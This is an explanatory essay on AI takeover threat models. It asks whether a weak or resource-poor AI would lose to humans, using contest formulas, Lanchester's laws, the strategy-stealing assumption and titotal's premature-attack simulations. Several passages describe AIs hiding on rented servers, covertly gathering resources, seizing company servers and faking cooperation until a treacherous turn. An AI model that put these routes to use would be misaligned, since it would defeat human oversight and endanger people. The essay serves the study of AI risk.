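# Would an AI with weak strategy or few resources lose to competent humans?

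## The claim that a weak AI would lose, and the terms it uses

The argument from weakness is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) would lose a contest with humans because it lacks strategic skill, resources or allies. It is part of the debate about AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain control of the future and humans cannot take it back. People who consider takeover a serious risk usually argue for it in steps, and at some point they assume that the AI could win. Carlsmith (2021) uses six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power is good for and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look attractive to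 deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, and cause great damage; (5) their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Someone who expects a weak AI to lose can accept most of this and still reject the step from seeking power to holding it, which Carlsmith himself calls "non-trivial". Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, makes the disputed assumption his first premise. He argues that it is practically possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.

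The popular form of the doubt is short. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, responded in 2016 to the idea of an AI wiping out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" They would then, he suggested, turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt this remark and similar ones as a formal argument about checkpoints. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten anyone, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down, and at each point they could intervene. (Schmidt seems to have changed his mind since. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, chiefly because of malicious use.)

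### The argument in premises

The checkpoints are opportunities for humans. The argument from weakness is about deficits on the AI's side, and it needs stating separately:

1. In a contest with humans, the AI would have less strategic skill, fewer resources or fewer allies than the people opposing it.
2. A side that is weaker than its opponent in one of these respects usually loses.
3. Therefore the AI would probably lose.

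Strategic skill is the ability to predict how opponents will respond, plan around those responses, judge one's own chances and adapt when a plan fails. Resources are the things an agent can use to carry out a plan, such as computing power, money, access, weapons, machines and time. Allies are people, institutions or other AI systems that help an agent, knowingly or not.

The claim is about an AI with weak strategy "or" few resources, so it covers an AI whose only known weakness is a lack of money. For the claim to hold, lack of money alone must usually be enough to lose a contest. That is far harder to defend than the claim that a side with no skill, money or allies tends to lose.

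Suppose a man inherits a small chain of bakeries, along with cash in the bank and the goodwill of its staff and suppliers. He has resources and allies, but he cannot foresee how anyone will react to him. He cuts prices to drive out a rival, the rival matches him, he cuts again, and within a year the cash is gone. An experienced manager might have helped him keep the business without making him any shrewder. A deficit need not last, because an agent can often turn one of these assets into another. Money can buy advice, and a persuasive person can raise money. Much of Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might gain power consists of such conversions. For example, a system could hack its way to funds or computing power and use them to pay people for physical work. He adds limits to nearly every item. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, some research needs laboratories and slow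 experiments, and large infrastructure is hard to hide.

The most similar published argument is in Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022). It compares Alice, a stone age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he has inherited the discoveries of everyone in between and lives among people who coordinate with him. A mind slightly better than the best human mind should therefore not be expected to match what whole societies do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI may also have no wages, property or legal rights, and people may distrust it.

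These examples involve two different assumptions. One is that whoever has more control now will tend to have a larger share later. The other is that whoever is more intelligent now will have a larger share later, even if a rival starts with more of everything else. AI Impacts knows of no good reason to believe the claim about intelligence, and cites the modest rewards for intelligence among humans, where people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ. But this evidence concerns differences within one species, in an orderly economy where few people are trying to seize power, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of a much wider gap. The emphasis on society does not clearly favour humans either, since Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with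 one another.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the real world is so chaotic that very elaborate long-range plans soon stop being useful. They point to Swedish army entrance tests, on which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Executive pay is a loose measure of power, and the data again cover only humans. But if Barak and Edelman are right about chaos, their point also weakens part of the argument that a weak AI would lose. Once an AI reached the level beyond which more strategic skill brings little benefit, being somewhat worse at strategy than its opponents would do it little harm. The argument would then have to rest on the AI's lack of resources and allies.

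### Misaligned and rogue AI

The premises don't include a reason for the conflict between the AI and the humans. The usual explanation in this literature is that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers or users intended, whether or not those goals are malicious. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. His wish left out most of what he cared about, though he meant no harm by it.

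A rogue AI is a system that has escaped human control and acts on goals of its own. A misaligned system need not be rogue, since it may stay safely under supervision for as long as it is used, though some writers use "going rogue" for the whole problem of misalignment. Whether an AI would win a contest with humans is a separate question from whether its goals must be bad for the contest to occur.

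### What counts as winning

Carlsmith worries that nearly all humans could permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many competing ones. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) uses "defeat" in a more violent sense, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Here, "takeover" covers both outcomes. It must be irreversible but need not involve any deaths.

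The standard term for the strength that a takeover would need is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to bring "complete world domination". That is hard to test against particular cases, so Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower standard. An actor must have the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to advance. A weapon that its owner would never use therefore does not give a decisive advantage. Pimpale's nearest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower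 balked at how many people it would kill.

He also lists reasons to doubt that intelligence easily produces one. A new weapon may need power and slow physical experiments, the victim may be able to retaliate, and secrets leak to competitors. If several AI projects improve together over months or years, any one of them might never get far enough ahead.

An AI could do terrible harm without coming close to domination. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) therefore introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala calls a risk catastrophic if it could do serious damage on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. An AI might gain this advantage through skill in a single field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or the manipulation of people, even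 if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala observes that human intelligence is already enough to do enormous damage with the right access, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

### Four claims that people run together

"A weak AI would lose" can mean any of the following:

- The AI would not try.
- It would try and fail.
- It would fail harmlessly.
- Its failure would prevent later attempts.

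The numbered argument supports only the claim that an AI which tried would fail. The other claims each need their own premises, and they sometimes conflict with one another.

The claim that a weak AI would not try to defeat humans assumes that the AI can tell it would lose, and judging one's own chances is part of strategic skill. The claim therefore suits an AI that has few resources but good judgement, because one with bad judgement might attack even when it had no chance of winning. Restraint may also be temporary. In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on humans once it is strong enough to win.

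The claim that a failed attempt would be harmless is much stronger than the claim that it would fail. Sotala describes a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many groups build AI systems that are misaligned and only moderately capable. Each system reasons that a stronger rival may soon appear, so it attacks now even though its chance of success is slim. Society contains the attacks, but only after they do catastrophic damage. Sotala offers the scenario as an illustration and assigns it no probability, but it shows that defeat does not imply harmlessness. In his terms, an AI with a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one could kill ten million people and still lose.

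Small chances of success add up over repeated attempts, so it matters whether one failure would prevent the next attempt. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice they would hardly be independent, because people would learn from a failed attack that served as a warning shot, and the next attempt would face better defences. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough, since people can recognise a problem without solving it, more capable systems would be harder to catch, and some developers would continue regardless. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe short of takeover could even leave the world worse prepared for the next AI that gets out of control, by weakening institutions and long-term planning.

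### Weaker than whom?

Strength and weakness are relative to an opponent. A burglar who could have broken into any house fifty years ago may be unable to get past today's alarms. Carlsmith makes the same point about hacking, where an AI's absolute skill matters less than how well it does against the defences of its time. Those defences may include AI.

Barak and Edelman compare AI with humans who have AI help, rather than with humans alone. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI, and ask how large an advantage the all-AI firm would have. AI Impacts gives a more everyday example. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. On this view, an AI could be far more capable than any unaided person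 and still be weaker than people who use AI tools.

The reasoning depends on whether the humans' AI systems would stay on their side. Karnofsky considers the possibility that AIs across the world would coordinate, including the ones people were relying on for help. In that case, every system that people had counted as an ally would help the attacker instead. Counting AI systems therefore gives little indication of the balance of strength unless it is clear which ones humans can trust.

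### The grandmaster

People who expect an AI to win often reason from chess. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives the example of a game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. His opponent can't predict which moves he will use to win, because anyone who could do so reliably would be as good as he is, but can be confident that he will find the better moves. By the same reasoning, a superior mind could defeat humanity by means that no human can name beforehand, and critics' failure to think of a workable plan is no evidence that none exists.

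The analogy requires a large and complicated space of possible strategies. At noughts and crosses, Carlsen would do no better than a careful child. AISafety.info accepts this condition but replies that the real world meets it, with markets to exploit, people to persuade, computers to break into and weapons to invent, perhaps all at the same time. It matters more here that both chess players start with the same pieces, so the analogy shows only that much greater skill wins from an equal position. Games at odds can measure how much material the better player can give up and still win.

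The grandmaster example challenges the numbered argument's premise that a side short of resources or allies usually loses. Karnofsky instead denies the other premise, that the AI would be short of them. He supposes that AIs are no cleverer than people. Using a forecasting model in which training a system takes far more computing power than running it, he calculates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would equal some 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and recruit human helpers. The numbers depend heavily on the model, but that many copies would not be a weak AI, so their victory would not be a case of the weaker side winning.

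So the two views can both be true. AISafety.info expects that a weak AI might just obey, that one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and that only a sufficiently capable one would try to take control. The criticism of the checkpoints argument by Swoboda and colleagues also applies only to very capable AI. They doubt that people could switch off a superintelligence, since it would foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere. But they use the word in Bostrom's sense, an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain, which excludes an AI with poor strategic judgement. The remaining dispute is over how powerful an AI would have to be to win, and whether it would act before it reached that point.

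Several kinds of evidence are relevant to this claim. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how much skill offsets a given shortage of resources, but they have to choose the assumptions. Handicapped games measure the same trade-off under fixed rules. Small forces have sometimes beaten large ones in historical contests with real stakes, though all the forces were human and the best-known cases may be well known because they are unusual. Experiments can measure how well current AI agents bargain, persuade and gather resources, and AI agents' attacks on real systems in 2026 show what some of them did outside a controlled test. Takeover exercises and expert forecasts address the contest between AI and humans directly, but nobody has observed such a contest, so they rely on participants' judgement.

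## Models of how skill and resources trade off

A side with few resources can win if it uses them well enough. How well it must use them depends on the kind of contest. Military theorists have studied this trade-off for more than a century.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the rate at which two armies destroy each other. (M. Osipov, a Russian, did the same independently at about the same time.) Let A and B be the number of soldiers on each side. Let α be the rate at which one soldier of A puts soldiers of B out of action, and β the rate at which one soldier of B does the same to A. If every soldier can see and aim at the enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

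dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Now multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides become −αβAB, so the two left-hand sides are equal, and it follows that

αA² − βB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, army A wins if αA² is larger than βB² at the start, where A and B are the numbers of soldiers in each army and α and β are the effectiveness of each soldier. If B has ten times as many soldiers, B² is a hundred times A², so each soldier of A must be more than a hundred times as effective as each soldier of B. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that even an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers more than four times as effective as the enemy's to win.

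The requirement is so steep because a larger army has two advantages. It fires more shots, and it has more soldiers left to fire after each loss. If a thousand soldiers fight a hundred of equal quality, the square law predicts that the thousand will destroy the hundred and lose about five of their own.

Some fighting does not let everyone shoot at once. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes ancient combat as a series of one-on-one duels, in which the soldiers waiting behind contribute nothing until their turn comes. Artillery crews who shell an area without seeing their targets are in a similar position, since their hits depend on how many enemies happen to be there. Each side's losses are then proportional to A multiplied by B:

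dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing one equation by the other gives αA − βB = constant, which is the linear law. Under this law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs only a little more than ten times the effectiveness to win. In the battle of a thousand against a hundred, the thousand still win but lose a hundred soldiers. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) concludes that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor soldiers under the square law but not under the linear law.

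*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. Real battles are harder to classify. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* applies the square-law equations to the Somme and Verdun, although artillery did much of the killing in both. Researchers have also fitted Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, but simulations of particular battles often diverge from what happened, partly because chance plays a large role in combat. The laws are more useful for understanding why numbers matter than for predicting who will win.

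Under the square law, a smaller army can also make up for its size by fighting the enemy one part at a time, an advantage that α leaves out. Suppose the thousand soldiers arrive in separate groups of ten, and the hundred fight each group in turn. Each group reduces A² by 10², or 100. After a hundred such fights A² has fallen from 10,000 to zero, so the smaller army has fought a force ten times its size to a draw, with no better weapons or training. Arranging such a sequence of fights takes strategic skill, which is worth as much here as a hundredfold advantage in α. So the number of people who oppose an AI matters less than whether they would act together.

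### Covert and digital conflict

Lanchester's basic model has two isolated sides and no reinforcements. But an AI might copy itself or recruit people during a conflict, and its opponents might call on other governments and companies. Similarly, counting only the Spanish conquistadors would leave out the local allies who fought beside them.

Hacking also differs from attrition because a single action can affect many machines at once, instead of wearing the other side down a unit at a time. An attacker with one stolen password may get into ten thousand machines, and an engineer who changes that password may shut the attacker out of all of them. Missile combat between warships is a somewhat better comparison, because the defence can hold completely until it is overloaded. If a fleet fires 40 missiles at ships that can shoot down 35, five get through, but none would if the ships could shoot down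 40. A small improvement on either side may therefore decide the outcome, which a ratio of overall strength would not show.

Concealment also affects how many fighters a side needs. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* includes a mixed case in which one side aims at visible targets while the other fires into an area. If A is the number of hidden fighters and B the number of exposed ones, the hidden side loses fighters at the rate βAB, as under the linear law, and the exposed side loses them at the rate αA, as under the square law. The quantity αA − ½βB² then stays constant, so ten hidden fighters can defeat a thousand exposed ones if α is more than 50,000 times β. The ratio can be enormous even when both sides have the same weapons, because β now depends on how often a blind shot hits a particular hidden fighter. Doubling the area in which the fighters might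 be hiding roughly halves β.

An AI running unnoticed on rented servers would resemble the hidden side until somebody found it. Its opponents could then aim at it, and their numbers would matter much more. The model therefore gives much stronger reason to expect a small AI to lose after humans have located it than before.

### A formula for contests in general

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and patent races often use a formula that doesn't depend on how the two sides fight. For an AI against humans it can take this form:

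p = (sR)^m / ((sR)^m + R′^m)

Here p is the AI's chance of winning, R is its resources and R′ is the humans' resources. The number s is the AI's skill relative to the humans', so s = 10 means the AI gets ten times as much out of each unit of resources. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. The stronger side nearly always wins when m is large, but the weaker side has a fair chance of winning by luck when m is small.

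Suppose the AI has 1 per cent of the resources, humans have the other 99 per cent, and the AI is ten times as skilled. With m = 1, its chance of winning is 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9 per cent. With m = 2, it is 100 / (100 + 9,801), or about 1 per cent. The table gives the results for other levels of skill with the same split of resources.

| AI's skill relative to humans | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
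|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 times | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 99 times | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 76% | 91% | 99% |

An AI with poor strategy and plenty of resources does no better. If it has half of all resources but a tenth of the humans' skill, its chance of winning is again about 9 per cent for m = 1 and 1 per cent for m = 2. The formula therefore supports both versions of the argument from weakness, provided the AI's advantage in skill or resources is much smaller than its deficit in the other.

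The formula is hard to apply because nobody has measured s or m for a contest between AI and humans, and the answer is sensitive to both. It also requires less skill to offset a shortage of resources than the square law does. Because s multiplies the AI's resources before the exponent is applied, an AI with a ninety-ninth of its opponents' resources always breaks even at s = 99. Under the square law, an army outnumbered 99 to 1 would need to be 9,801 times as effective. The formula also keeps s the same however the AI spends its resources, so it can't represent skill at finding targets the opponent has left unguarded.

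The formula also applies only to a contest that has already begun, but a side with a 1 per cent chance of winning may prefer to make a deal or wait.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

With m = 1 and equal skill, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. The strategy-stealing assumption leads to a similar result without a formula for combat. It is named after a proof in game theory that applies to games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. An extra mark never does harm, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. Hence the second player has no such strategy. The proof does not show how to play, and it fails in games like chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage.

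Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* extends the idea of copying to groups of different sizes. The game must be unit-sum, meaning that the players divide a fixed total, and symmetric, meaning that the rules treat all players alike. Suppose one coalition contains 99 per cent of the players and its opponents are the rest. The large coalition can divide itself into 99 groups, each as big as the opposing one, and have each group independently adopt the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share, so the large coalition expects at least 99 per cent of the total.

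Taylor also proves that a minority is not guaranteed its proportional share. In one of her games, each player chooses a number, and those who chose the most popular number divide the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, so with a hundred numbers available, an outsider has a 1 per cent chance of matching it. But a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games even a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half of the total.

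In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano supposes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources useful for many purposes, such as money, computing power and political standing. If the assumption holds and humans with aligned AI control 99 per cent of resources, a misaligned AI with 1 per cent should end up with about 1 per cent of the influence. Humans could do even better by working together to shut it down.

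Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and he examined many ways it could be false. The most serious is a failure of alignment. Humans can match a misaligned AI's planning only if they have AI systems of similar ability working for them. If those systems are also misaligned, humans have no means of copying the strategy.

Other failures could occur even if alignment were solved:

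- An AI could threaten to kill people, who may have no equally effective threat to make in return, because a computer program doesn't depend on food, clean air or a living body.
- People could hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Christiano says that this particularly concerns him.
- An AI that cares more about the distant future than most people do could put more of its resources into influencing it. Christiano expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage and to leave the rest of the argument intact.

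Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that people could steal a strategy they did not understand. He argued that an aligned AI would do worse than a rival with no user to obey if it deferred to its user's mistaken wishes. Christiano replied that he meant wishes such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leave the choice of method to the AI. This partly answers the objection, but only for users who give such broad instructions and then follow the AI's advice.

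Copying also takes time and information. Humans cannot copy a surprise attack and launch it first unless they already know that the attacker exists. Taylor's proof also relies on a fixed total, and war changes that total. Suppose each side could start a war that it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that would otherwise destroy everyone. Humans value victory at 3, survival under the AI's rule at 2 and destruction at 0. The AI values only its own victory. If humans attack, they can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If they wait and the AI attacks, they can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Surrender gives them 2, so they surrender. Both sides have exactly the same weapons, but the AI wins because it has less to lose from a war.

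### Would the AI stay poor?

All these models take each side's resources as given, but Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs would not stay short of resources for long. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year.

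These copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each had the skill and resources of an average worker, they would have a 5 to 10 per cent chance of winning under the contest formula with m = 1, and roughly 1 per cent or less with m = 2. Karnofsky treats this number of copies as a starting point, since they could use their earnings and research to multiply into billions. They would also need somewhere to run where humans could not switch them off. He suggests that human allies might buy property for them, or that the AIs might take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. In his view, restricting AI to a few machines would not remove the danger, since a single escaped system could rent or steal the computing power that everyone else had left idle.

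The weakest step in this argument is the one from having many AI copies to those copies taking control. A developer who could run 300 million copies would decide what they worked on and own whatever they earned. AI Impacts also asks how much of the new mental labour would go towards taking power for the AIs themselves. If 1 per cent of the work done by Karnofsky's copies could go to that purpose without anyone noticing, it would be equivalent to 3 million conspirators, which is a formidable number but far smaller than a tenth of the workforce.

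A takeover would also need more than labour. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. More engineers might have shortened both projects, but the work would still have required materials, factories and tests. Scientists now publish more than a hundred times as many articles a year as they did seventy years ago, but the rate of discovery has not obviously risen a hundredfold. The comparison is crude, since articles are a poor measure of progress and later discoveries may be harder to make. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of extra researchers would quickly produce decisive weapons.

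Human helpers would also create risks for the AI. If it relied on one person to be its public face, it would depend on that person's loyalty, and a government could freeze the bank accounts it used to pay its other helpers. Successful leaders have usually relied on more than bribes and threats. Experiments could partly answer how far an AI could do without personal presence, and some have begun to test AI agents' ability to persuade people and gather resources.

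An AI might also fail because of poor judgement. Complex software has bugs, and developers mostly fix the ones that affect its intended work, so an AI might be excellent at its job but make elementary mistakes when it tried to seize power, which it had never practised. Its failure would warn people, and if defences then improved faster than AI capabilities, later systems might never catch up. But ordinary work may prepare an AI for taking power better than this suggests. Companies want AI systems that can plan, negotiate, find security flaws and run large organisations, and an AI trained to do these things would have practised much of what a takeover requires.

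The humans in the contest would have organisations and tools as well. AI Impacts argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else does not get technology that is twice as good, only a larger share of the technology society has already produced. So the AI would be competing against a whole society equipped with AI tools. The value of those tools depends on the speed of the contest. Being able to do sums mentally gives someone little advantage in a large financial decision, because other people will take the trouble to use a calculator, but it gives a real advantage in a supermarket, where they often won't. By the same reasoning, humans with AI tools might keep up with an autonomous AI in a struggle lasting years but fall behind in one lasting minutes.

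Carlsmith's discussion of how power-seeking would succeed or fail combines these considerations. Each time an AI converts one asset into another, by the routes he lists, humans also get a chance to notice and stop it. As a simple illustration, suppose an AI starts with 1 per cent of resources and can double its holdings every month, while human holdings stay the same. It would need seven months to catch up. If humans have a 10 per cent chance each month of catching and stopping it, the AI has a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long. If humans have a 30 per cent chance each month, the AI's chance falls to 8 per cent.

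With ten times the humans' skill, the AI would need only four doublings to reach an even contest under the formula above, and at the same 30 per cent monthly risk its chance of getting there would rise from 8 to 24 per cent. A more skilled AI should also be harder to catch. The calculation favours the AI by keeping the risk constant, because the seventh doubling would involve 64 times as much new property as the first and be much harder to hide. But it also assumes that discovery would stop the AI, when people who discover it gathering resources may argue about what to do or decide that it is too profitable to stop.

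An AI with poor strategic judgement would be more likely to expose itself at each of these steps, so the argument that it would lose is fairly strong, unless someone else supplies the judgement. The argument is weaker for an AI that is short only of money and machines, because the shortage may last only as long as humans can detect and stop its attempts to get more.

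## Whether a weak AI would attack or wait

An AI that knows it has only a 1 per cent chance of winning a fight with humans can do what people ask and wait for a better opportunity, so the defeat expected from its weakness never happens. People watching it would see nothing unusual, because an AI that shared its developers' goals would also do what they asked.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines how an AI's good behaviour could mislead people. At first, AI systems cause accidents because they are not clever enough. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Better systems have fewer accidents, so engineers conclude from years of real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers later test a far more general AI in a closed environment. It cooperates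 more reliably with each improvement, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

The engineers' data were accurate, but they came only from systems too weak to win. More intelligence helps such a system make fewer mistakes and see more clearly why cooperating benefits it. The treacherous turn comes once a system is strong enough to win, when the same intelligence makes it more dangerous.

An attack need not follow years of plotting. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it has no better way to please anyone. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea until it is stronger. Tests run before it had the idea could not have uncovered the plan, because the plan did not yet exist.

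If an AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it may be indifferent to its own termination, since the successor would keep pursuing those goals. It would then lose very little by waiting.

Waiting for the right moment takes good judgement, so the treacherous turn suits an AI with strong strategic skill and few resources. An AI with poor strategic skill might attack years too early, or miss its best chance and never attack.

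A period without an attack is stronger evidence that an AI is aligned if a misaligned AI of the same strength would have been likely to attack. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be misaligned or not, and that a misaligned AI of its strength would have a 30 per cent chance of attacking within a year. If a year passes without an attack, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50 to 41 per cent. If a misaligned AI that weak would almost never attack, the probability stays close to 50 per cent.

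### The most overconfident AI attacks first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that if many AIs were secretly planning to take over, the least competent one would attack too early, even if most of them judged the timing well. The title refers to a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team carefully plans an attack, he charges in alone, and the whole team dies.

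He gives several reasons to expect AIs to plan incompetently. Highly intelligent people can hold foolish beliefs. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and Brian Josephson, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, believed in psychokinesis. An AI might likewise be superhuman at mathematics and no better at geopolitics than a dull human. Predicting the outcome is also extremely hard, because an AI would have to foresee how billions of people would respond, and perhaps whether a weapon would work when testing it would expose the AI.

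In titotal's simplest model, each of a thousand AIs estimates how many years it must spend gathering resources and knowledge before an attack would be likely to succeed (he suggests a threshold of 80 per cent). The correct answer is 10 years. The estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds are within two years of the truth. Each AI attacks when its estimated time is up. When titotal simulated this many times, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years, and never close to 10.

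The result is easy to check without a simulation. The lowest of a thousand independent draws from a normal distribution falls on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attack comes on average at 10 − 3.24 × 2, or about 3.5 years. The most likely time is a little later, at 3.8 years, which agrees with titotal's figure. The first attacker waits the full 10 years only if no AI underestimates. The chance of that is one half for a single AI and halves with each one added.

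| Number of AIs | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

titotal also ran the model with 10 AIs and with 3. With 10, he puts the most likely time at 7.5 years, slightly later than the exact value of about 7.2. With 3, he finds a decent chance that the first attack is on time and "an equally good chance" that it is four or more years early. The exact probabilities are 12.5 and 6.7 per cent, so an attack that early is only about half as likely as one on time.

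The AIs in this model all start at once, whereas developers release real systems one after another. In a second version, titotal spreads the releases over five years. The preparation time an AI needs falls from 10 years for the earliest systems to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Across 10,000 runs, the first attack comes after a median of 1.7 years, and the attacker underestimates the time it needs by a median of 7.6 years. The better planners are released too late to stop the earlier ones from alerting humans to the threat.

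The AIs do win in one version of the scenario, where they are released over 50 years and the time each new one needs for a takeover falls from 100 years to 1. An early AI plans to attack around year 100, and even one that is 30 years too optimistic waits until year 70. An AI released in year 50 needs only a year and estimates this almost perfectly, so it attacks successfully in year 51. But if the earliest AIs need 70 years, one that is 20 years too optimistic attacks in year 50, just before the more competent AI would. The AIs therefore do well if capabilities improve quickly and the early systems' estimates are not too far off, which means takeover must look so difficult at first that even a poor strategist would wait decades.

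### If the AIs make the same mistake

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that its thousand AIs make independent errors. Real AI systems would have much in common. A few companies might build most of them with similar methods and data, and many might be copies of a single system. If one of these copies overestimated how long it needed, the others probably would too.

Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each AI's error then has a large part that all the AIs share and a small part of its own. The individual part has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years. The lowest of a thousand estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations, or about 2 years, below the group's mean, so the expected first attack moves from year 3.5 to about year 8. The shared error can also delay all the AIs, and in roughly one case in seven even the AI with the lowest estimate would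 wait at least the full 10 years.

Correlated errors also shorten the time people have to react. The first attack comes about six and a half years before the average AI is ready to move if errors are independent, but only two years before if their correlation is 0.9. A thousand copies of one system would therefore behave more like two or three independent AIs than like a thousand.

A wider spread of estimates would instead make the first attack come sooner. titotal notes that people's answers to similar questions vary far more than the estimates in his model. If the errors were independent and the standard deviation were 3 years instead of 2, the first attack would come within a few months.

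The average estimate might also be wrong. AIs that companies had trained to be cautious might all overestimate the difficulty of takeover. Or some AIs might refuse to attack until they were 99.999 per cent certain of victory, so even a premature attack would probably succeed. titotal accepts that such AIs could exist but doubts that all of them would be so careful.

The model also does not include the probability that an early attack succeeds. An AI that needs 10 years for an 80 per cent chance of victory must have some chance after three and a half. If its chance grew in proportion to preparation time, the first attack would succeed 28 per cent of the time. If its chance grew with the fourth power of preparation time, the attack would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. The second assumption seems closer to what titotal has in mind, and it may be more realistic for a plan whose parts must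 all work together, but nobody knows how the chance would grow.

### Warning shots

titotal wants to show that humanity would get a warning shot, a failed or limited attack that alerts people before the danger becomes unstoppable. He thinks it would not have to be very destructive. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and passengers were still taking off their shoes at airports twenty years later. Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. He expects that after several attacks by AIs, governments would restrict AI development drastically or ban it.

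A failed attack could also reassure people, because the AI that most misjudges its chances may be just as bad at fighting, and its attempt might look laughable. titotal thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs, because a series of attacks, each a little stronger than the last, would persuade almost anyone of the danger. But if the AIs' errors were strongly correlated, a great many attackers might follow one odd failure fairly soon, with no gradual series in between.

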